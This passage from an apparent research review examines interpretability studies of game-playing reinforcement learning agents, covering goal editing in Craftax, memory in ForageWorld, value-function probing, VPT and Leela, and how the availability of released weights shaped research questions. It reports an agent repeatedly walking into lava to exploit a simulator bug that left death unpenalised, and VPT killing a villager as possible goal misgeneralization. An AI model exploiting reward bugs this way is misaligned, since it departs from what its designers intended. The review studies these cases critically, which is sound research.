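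The new tasks were also close to what the agent could already do. Most were achievements in the normal game, and the other two were useful for exploring. A helpful control would reward something the agent had no reason to learn, such as standing next to a table. If that needed just as few weights, the small number would be better evidence about this kind of training than about the agent's earlier goals.

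Bush also compared which weights changed most under different rewards. The agent seemed to have a separate set of weights for each goal, with no shared part that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. Bush interprets this to mean that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals. One reflex might be to approach and hit a nearby cow, and another to mine any coal in view. Retraining on cows would then strengthen the first reflex relative to the others. This interpretation resembles shard theory, which had also shaped the maze researchers' expectations.

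Reflexes are a plausible explanation, but the transplants can't rule out planning, because a planning agent might also start hunting cows after a small change in what it valued. Bush calls the results inconclusive on whether the weights contain editable goals.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could put the only cow behind a stone wall and leave the agent without a pickaxe, but with trees nearby. An agent that approaches cows by reflex would stop at the wall, while one that worked out the steps would collect wood, make a pickaxe and dig through. The normal game also rewards making a pickaxe, so researchers would need to check whether the cow-hunting agent makes one sooner when the cow is behind the wall than when it is in the open. Levels like this are easy to build because Craftax stores the whole state of the game as a single object.

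### ForageWorld: an agent that has to remember where food is

In ordinary Craftax, an agent can often act well on what it sees. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) changed the game to make it depend more on memory. In their version, ForageWorld, the agent lives on a 96×96 map but sees only the 9×11 squares around it. It eats cows, which appear in scattered patches that run out as it eats and then slowly refill. It also has to drink, sleep and avoid predators. Every episode has a new map.

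The reward depends on four measurements, health, food, water and energy:

reward = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(water) + s(energy))

Here, s is 1 if the measurement is above 5, 0 if it equals 5, and −1 if it is below 5. An agent with all four measurements above 5 earns 0.5 per step. If hunger pushes one of them below 5, the agent earns 0.3, and if three are below 5, it loses 0.1. The formula has no term that rewards exploring or returning to a known patch.

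Their main agent has about 6.5 million parameters and a recurrent layer of 512 units, which carries information from one step to the next. It trained for 3 billion steps, which took one or two days on a large graphics card. In most of the experiments described here, it was also trained to report its current position relative to where it started. The group released its code and analysis tools.

The agents learned to begin an episode by exploring in loops. Each loop left the starting point in a new direction and came back. Later in the episode, the agents mostly went straight from one known food patch to another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees.

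The agents needed memory to do this. Those without the recurrent layer got stuck walking around small areas and died much sooner. Since the patches are usually out of sight, an agent that returns directly to them must have stored something about their location.

### How the agents choose a patch

To find out what else the agents remember, the group examined 7,978 decisions by five agents about whether to return to a patch. They fitted a logistic regression to each patch's history as it stood 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was about a sixth as large.

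These preferences suggest that the agents keep track of several things about each patch. However, the regression doesn't include distance to the patch. A patch the agent has just left is probably close, so the apparent preference for recent patches could be a preference for near ones. The regression also explains little of the behaviour. Its reported fit implies that it gave the correct answer a geometric average probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

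### Can the network predict where it will be?

The evidence for planning comes from linear decoders, which are probes that predict a number. From the recurrent layer's activations, they could predict the agent's position better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the future and equally far into the past. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so this range would cover much of the journey to the next meal. In a later summary also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the result a strong indicator of planning. They find it striking because nothing in training required the agent to predict the future.

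But training did require the agent to report its present position. When the group removed that task, the decoders did no better than chance on both past and future positions, so an agent trained only to survive showed no sign of this foresight.

Removing the task had little effect on how the agents moved, although they did worse on large maps. So the agents didn't need a position code that a linear decoder could read to produce the loops and return trips. This weakens the link between the decoded future and the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

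An agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. A sleeping agent will stay where it is, and one halfway through a straight walk will probably continue. The group measured chance by the agent's average displacement per step. A stricter baseline would be a decoder given the agent's current position, its last few moves and everything in view. If the network's activations still gave better predictions, they would have to contain information about where the agent was going.

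The group also doesn't report editing an agent's activations to send it to a different patch, the way researchers changed agents' routes in Sokoban. ForageWorld provides good evidence that model-free agents learn to explore and remember, but it's still unclear whether they plan their trips.

### Testing a value function with edited scenes

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied what an agent expects instead of where it is going. They trained an agent without memory on Craftax-Classic, using a single seed, and studied a checkpoint saved after 10 billion steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 recorded episodes. About 35% of worlds have no diamond by default, according to release notes on Safety CLI, a software-security site, so the agent probably found one in just over half of the worlds where it could.

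They edited only one part of an observation and measured how the value function's estimate changed. For diamonds, they took the moment just before the agent first collected one and made four versions of the scene, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. If the value function reflects the rules of the game, the version with both should have the highest value. They left out scenes in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe.

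| Expected ranking | Correct | If rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 3,330 of 3,483 (95.61%) | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 5,757 of 6,567 (87.67%) | 25% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,870 of 1,883 (99.31%) | 50% |

A value function could pass the first two tests without learning that the diamond and the pickaxe are useful only together. Suppose it starts from 0.1, adds 0.3 for a diamond and adds 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. It correctly ranks the scene with both highest, at 0.6, but it adds 0.3 for the diamond even when the agent has no pickaxe to mine it. To establish that the agent's value function has learned the rule, the researchers would need to show that the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. They could calculate this from the estimates they already have.

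They did make this kind of comparison for food and water. In 98.47% of cases where the agent's health was low, seeing water added more to the value when the agent was thirsty than when it wasn't. For cows and hunger, the figure was 99.82%. These results are better evidence that the value function combines what is in view with what the agent needs, because simply adding the two effects couldn't produce them.

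### The inventory as a record of progress

Naderi and colleagues also noticed that the estimated value starts high and falls to almost zero over an episode. This makes sense, because the agent can earn each achievement's point only once. But an agent without memory can't recall which points it has already earned.

They suspected that the agent uses its inventory as a substitute. An agent carrying an iron pickaxe must already have earned the points for wood, stone and several tools. To test this, they took one early and one late observation from each episode and swapped their inventories. The late inventory lowered the value in both scenes in 89.1% of episodes.

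This tendency can outweigh the rules for using tools. The value function usually gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. The researchers see this as a limitation of their method for common resources. But the lower value may well be right, since an agent without a pickaxe can normally still earn the point for making one. Researchers therefore have to consider both the tool rules and all the remaining rewards before deciding what the network has failed to learn.

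### Why so many episodes ended in lava

The agent died by walking into lava in 69.0% of the recorded episodes, and in 78.0% of the episodes in which it had already collected a diamond. The reward made these deaths worthwhile, even though they look like mistakes.

In Craftax-Classic, losing a point of health costs 0.1 and recovering it earns 0.1. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the recovery is worth less than the loss. With γ = 0.99, losing a point now and recovering it 20 steps later is worth:

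−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018

Once the agent has few achievements left to earn, staying alive mostly brings small penalties. Walking into lava ended the episode without a penalty. In 99.2% of cases, the agent had almost run out of food, water or energy just before it walked into lava, so it was about to start losing health. The value function's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases.

The reward arithmetic is enough to explain the agent's behavior, although Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as "depressed". When they trained a new agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often than the first agent.

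The agent could exit through lava without a penalty because of a bug in the simulator. According to the corrections listed on the project's PyPI page, versions before 1.6.0 did not reduce the agent's reward for health lost in lava. Entering lava at full health (9 points) should reduce the reward by 0.9. The agent evidently trained under the old rule, so someone who repeats the experiment with a current version may not see the same behaviour.

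The agent was earning more of the reward it trained on, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. But someone who saw only the deaths might have concluded that the agent was incompetent or had learned a strange goal. Researchers need to check what the code rewarded before they infer goals from odd behaviour, because it may differ from the description of the game.

### Do correct rankings amount to a world model?

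Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model, meaning it has learned how the environment works well enough to anticipate what will happen. Their tests support a weaker claim, that its estimates depend on many of the things they should.

IRIS and DIAMOND, the Atari world models that Zhang studied, predict the next image, so researchers can check whether they predict that the ball will bounce. A value function, by contrast, outputs only one number. It can learn that facing a diamond with an iron pickaxe usually leads to a point on the next step, without representing that the diamond will disappear from the map and appear in the inventory.

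The choice of scenes makes this simpler explanation more likely. In every diamond test, the agent was already facing the diamond and about to collect it. The value function had been trained on many such moments, each followed immediately by a reward. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test diamonds further away.

A harder test would put the diamond across a stretch of water, which the agent can bridge by placing stone. Having stone should then raise the agent's value estimate more when water blocks the way than when there is a dry path, but only if the agent also has the iron pickaxe. A value function that showed this pattern in unfamiliar layouts would have to combine several cause-and-effect rules.

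Researchers should also check whether the agent starts to build the bridge. Naderi and colleagues report how their edits changed the value function's estimates, but not how they changed the agent's actions. In CoinRun, the value function's estimates were highest at the end wall, but the policy ran straight through it.

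## How availability shaped the questions that were studied

Researchers have mostly asked of each release the questions that its contents made easy to check.

| Release | What people can download | Network size | What counts as a correct answer | Main question asked | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Game source, trained networks | Five convolutional layers | Reaching a coin that researchers can move | Does the agent seek the coin or just run right? | No known internal target |
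| Procgen mazes | Game, trained networks, editing tools | 3.5 million parameters | The only route to the cheese | What draws the mouse to the cheese or the corner? | Only one kind of target |
| Sokoban | Boxoban levels, FAR AI's networks and probes | 1.29 million parameters | Pushes that solve the level | Does the network plan, and how? | No proxy goal in the levels |
| Leela | Networks, filtered puzzles, scripts | 109 million parameters (T82) | The best line in each puzzle | Does the network look ahead? | Little evidence about ordinary positions |
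| Atari model zoo | About a thousand agents, recorded play | Mostly four layers | The game's score | How do agents from different algorithms differ? | No tools for changing the games |
| MiniGrid | Environment, example training code | No standard network | The shortest path | How does a network choose its next move? | No shared agents |
| Craftax | Environment, training code | 5 to 6.5 million parameters in two studies | The known order of achievements | Does the agent represent goals or its future position? | What the agent sees already predicts most goals |

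The table is consistent with two explanations for this pattern. Researchers may have asked about plans in Sokoban because known solutions made plans easy to check, or they may have picked Sokoban because they already wanted to study plans. The reasons they gave for their choices, and what they did when the material they wanted didn't exist, are better evidence.

Du and Chung use "streetlight effect" to mean the danger of putting ease of investigation ahead of scientific value. They were writing about AI research agents, but people can make the same mistake.

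### Networks chosen because they were open

Research on Minecraft agents is a clear case of availability deciding what researchers studied. OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent with 250 million parameters. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from more than 230,000 in-game hours (about 26 years) of reinforcement learning. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose VPT because it was one of the largest and most capable open agents that act in a 3D world. More advanced agents existed, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA, but outsiders couldn't study them. The group probably couldn't have trained an agent comparable to VPT itself, given how much reinforcement learning that took.

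VPT's weights made some questions much easier to study than others. VPT works through a task that takes 3 to 10 minutes with a memory of only the last 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues plotted its attention weights and found that it attends to the last few frames and to some key moments further back, which may help it keep track of its progress.

Jucys and colleagues made less progress on VPT's goals. In one test, they gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore would earn 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree. VPT chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. That split is compatible with VPT choosing the ore anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time. Jucys and colleagues say that such tests need hundreds or thousands of episodes to be informative, and episodes with a large agent are expensive to run.

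They also made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. They call this goal misgeneralization, but also say VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If so, VPT may still have been trying to collect wood, just as the Pong agents may have been trying to hit a ball whose position they had misjudged.

*Mining the Diamond Miner*, another study of VPT, identifies an attention head that encodes attacking, although removing the head has little effect on performance. Jucys and colleagues' results suggest a reason. They found that removing one head's output changes VPT's actions only when VPT is uncertain, and VPT often gives attacking a probability above 99.99% when a tree is right in front of it. When several groups study the same network, one group's results can explain another's, but this doesn't show whether other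 agents work similarly. Sharkey and colleagues raise this concern about the whole field, since most research on the mechanisms inside networks has covered just three families of image and text models.

### AlphaZero, Leela and a list of suggested projects

A group that included DeepMind researchers and a former world chess champion used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They found many, a number of which appeared suddenly during training. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders who wanted to examine a similar chess network turned to Leela.

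*200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in interpretability from around the start of 2023, has 21 numbered suggestions on reinforcement learning. The first is to repeat some of the AlphaZero work on Leela. Others involve CoinRun, small grid worlds, decision transformers, Atari games such as Pong, and the Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues.

Researchers later studied most of these. Joseph Bloom analysed a small decision transformer in 2023, and studies of planning in Sokoban and look-ahead in Leela followed in 2024. The list may have influenced some of this work, since FAR AI's announcement of its Sokoban results links to the list. But Nanda, who disclaimed expertise in reinforcement learning, knew of only two main papers that tried to reverse-engineer such agents, one on AlphaZero and one on CoinRun. The list and the later studies may just reflect which networks and papers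 were already well known.

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network uses future moves, whereas the AlphaZero study asked which human concepts AlphaZero's network represents. AlphaZero's closed weights therefore seem to have determined which network outsiders studied, but not what they asked about it.

CoinRun and Sokoban are evidence that the availability of weights did not simply determine which questions were studied. Hilton and colleagues published a trained CoinRun network in 2020, and Nanda suggested using its internals to predict that it would run past a moved coin. The main CoinRun studies still haven't identified a target inside the network. For Sokoban, DeepMind had released levels but no agents, so Nanda suggested training a small one. Two groups trained their own networks and found plans in them.

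### Agents trained to suit a question

In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, Thomas Bush started with the question of whether an agent's goals can be edited, then looked for a suitable game. Bush explains that Sokoban was unsuitable because it gives the agent no other goal to pursue. Bush chose Craftax, hoping that its many tasks would encourage long-term reasoning that an agent could apply to different goals. The choice of network type was more practical, since that type had the best results in Craftax.

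The thesis on Heist began in a similar way. According to its summary, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the researcher wanted to extend the maze work to an agent that had to choose among several targets. The researcher used a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15 to make it easier to analyse. This network couldn't learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred levels, so the researcher trained it on an unlimited supply.

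These researchers relied on existing environments and training methods but didn't need anyone else's weights. Both Sokoban groups used DeepMind's levels and network design. Levels and training methods therefore seem to matter more than weights when a group can afford to train its own agent. Weights matter most for networks such as T82 and VPT, which few groups could afford to train.

Earlier findings also influenced what people studied. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues say they studied Sokoban because researchers already agreed that a particular kind of network plans when playing it. This is a sensible way to find out how a network plans, but if researchers keep choosing networks that already appear to plan, their results can't show how common planning is.

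Du and Chung's experiment with AI research agents suggests that having to train networks first may make them harder to study. When given trained networks, the agents recovered 75.8% of the known findings about the Sokoban network and 70.4% of those about a language model. In a third task, they had to train small recurrent networks themselves and recovered only 41.9% of the findings. They often worked on improving the networks' memory instead of explaining it. The topics also differed, so the need to train may account for only part of the gap.

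### When the right environment didn't exist

EleutherAI, an open research group, built a new environment called Minetester because the existing Minecraft tools were hard to adapt. The usual package, MineRL, runs on Malmo, a framework that Microsoft hadn't updated for about five years. Malmo runs on Minecraft, whose source code is closed. EleutherAI wanted to change the game's physics and eventually have several agents and people act together, so it based Minetester on Minetest, an open-source game engine.

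The first agent EleutherAI describes had a much simpler task, breaking wood. Standard training failed even at this until the developers restricted the agent's actions and rewarded it for getting near trees. They found what looked like tree detectors in the trained network. When they mirrored an image, the network's preferred turning direction reversed. It also turned towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings, so it wasn't just following dark patches. EleutherAI couldn't fully explain how the network did this. It still planned to add support for several agents.

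*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* shows more directly how missing material can change a question. It examines whether a cooperating agent keeps track of where its partner is going. In a 9×7 grid, two agents each received a private goal at the end of one of three corridors and lost points if they collided. The agents used a modified version of the network from the Sokoban studies.

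At the start of an episode, a probe on one agent's activations predicted its partner's corridor about as well as guessing, with an F1 score of 0.344, but by step five the score was 0.903. The post reports no baseline probe on the visible board, where the partner's position may already have revealed its corridor. Both agents ran on the same weights, so the result might partly reflect what the network would do in the partner's place. Adding the probe's vector to the activations slightly changed the next action but didn't redirect the agent.

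The author next tried Sokoban with two players. On ordinary levels, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid the penalty for moving. The author found no levels that required two players, and designing and training on new ones would have taken too much computing time. The author therefore switched to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with trained agents available to download.

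Those agents compress the whole 5×5 board into 64 numbers before the information reaches their memory. Adding a vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell what location or holder the agent now represented for the dish. The author had planned to examine a partner's intentions in a more complex game, but even an edit involving a visible object was hard to interpret with the available agents.

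Availability affected the research, but it rarely determined by itself which questions researchers studied. It mattered most when they lacked the resources to make a missing agent or environment themselves. This conclusion comes from a small number of projects whose researchers explained their choices. Projects abandoned for lack of material probably never appeared in print, so the published record may understate the effect.

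### Plans that line up with the board

The choice of network may have introduced another bias. Many of the clearest results come from networks whose activations correspond to locations in the game. In the Sokoban and maze networks, each channel is a map, and Leela's T82 has a separate list of numbers for each chess square. The evidence is weaker for the agents in Craftax, ForageWorld and Overcooked, whose activations don't have this layout.

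The games also differ, so the layout may not be the reason. Craftax and ForageWorld hide most of the map, and neither comes with known best sequences of moves. MiniGrid provides an exception, since researchers could often edit what MemoryDT remembered about an object despite the lack of a map, but that memory was of which object the agent had seen, not of a planned route.

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan stored square by square partly because a DRC's memory has the same shape as the board. They say such a layout is unlikely in agents with fully connected layers, such as agents that control simulated bodies. Researchers would have to probe a whole layer of those agents at once.

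That makes probing much harder. A layer of their network has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 activations. Since each square has its own 32 activations, one small probe can work for the whole board:

32 activations × 5 possible answers = 160 weights

Without this layout, each of the 64 squares would need its own probe of the whole layer:

64 squares × 2,048 activations × 5 possible answers = 655,360 weights

That is 4,096 times as many, so the probes would need more data and could more easily memorise the answers.

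A small probe can also miss a plan that is present. Suppose someone mixed the 2,048 activations together with a fixed rotation, then undid the rotation before the next layer. The network would play exactly as before. A probe that read only 32 of the mixed activations would get a little information from every square and would probably fail, but a probe of the whole layer could still find the plan.

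More powerful probes have the opposite problem, because they may compute a plan that the network doesn't have. Arghal and colleagues therefore had their plan probe predict all the moves at once. Predicting one move at a time would have let early guesses influence later ones, so the probe could have built part of the plan itself.

Researchers redirected the boxes by changing the maps, so the Sokoban network does use these plans. Bush and colleagues also found such maps in a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory. Box pushes were easiest to read at about block 10 and the agent's own moves at about block 16, as one would expect if the network works out the pushes first. But the ResNet's activations also keep the shape of the board, so this result doesn't show whether a network without that layout would plan.

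The best test would be to train an ordinary DRC on the same Boxoban levels as a network that flattens the board into a single list before passing it to its memory. It would be hard to give the two the same number of weights, because a standard LSTM layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 memory units has about 33.6 million, roughly 26 times as many as the whole network that Taufeeque and colleagues released. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints that solve the same share of levels, using the same whole-layer probes on both. They should also probe untrained copies, edit the apparent plans, and test whether extra thinking time helps.

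| Result in the flat network | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Probes find future pushes, and edits redirect boxes | Networks can plan without a board-shaped memory |
| Probes find future pushes, but edits have no effect | The probes may be reading information that the network doesn't use to choose moves |
| Probes fail, but thinking time helps | The network may have a plan in a form that the probes miss |
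| Probes fail, and thinking time doesn't help | A board-shaped memory probably helps networks learn to plan |

One result hints at the last possibility. Guez and colleagues found that thinking time didn't help an LSTM whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, but they didn't look for plans inside it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a comparison of three families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters, also suggests that the type of network matters. In all three families, larger models had information at the end of a line that could support a plan for what came next. Activation patching showed that only some models used this information, and how easily a probe could read it didn't predict which ones did.

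### What researchers have seldom studied

In most of these games, the agent can see its target, and the same kind of target earns the reward throughout training. The network therefore has little need to store which target the agent is pursuing. This may have made the maze results unusually clear-cut. The maze network had channels that tracked the cheese, while the Heist network used mostly the same channels for all its targets. The thesis summary suggests that networks may represent targets differently when the agent has several to choose from.

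Hidden or changing goals would be a better test. An agent could, for example, see an instruction once, lose sight of it, and then receive a different instruction halfway through the level. Researchers could build this in MiniGrid with little code, so a lack of environments doesn't explain why such tests are rare. They would still have to train the agent and follow its activations over many steps. Sharkey and colleagues note that most interpretability research concerns predictions at a single time step. In Heist, the researcher had to follow average activations through whole episodes to notice how the network marked unfinished parts of the maze.

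Researchers have seldom studied how goals and plans develop during training, and a lack of checkpoints doesn't fully explain why. The Atari zoo and the Heist project both have checkpoints from several stages of training, but the best-known results from each concern a single network. Nanda sensibly recommended understanding the final network before studying how it developed, but this order makes the second step easy to leave undone. The main obstacle is probably a shortage of analyses that researchers can repeat automatically on each checkpoint.

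The same shortage limits comparisons between training seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of structure in all five of the Sokoban networks they checked. But if only 55% of seeds produced that structure, all five networks would have it about 5% of the time. Finding it in ten out of ten networks would raise this lower limit on the share of seeds from 55% to 74%. Their program for labelling channels already exists, so most of the extra work would be training the networks.
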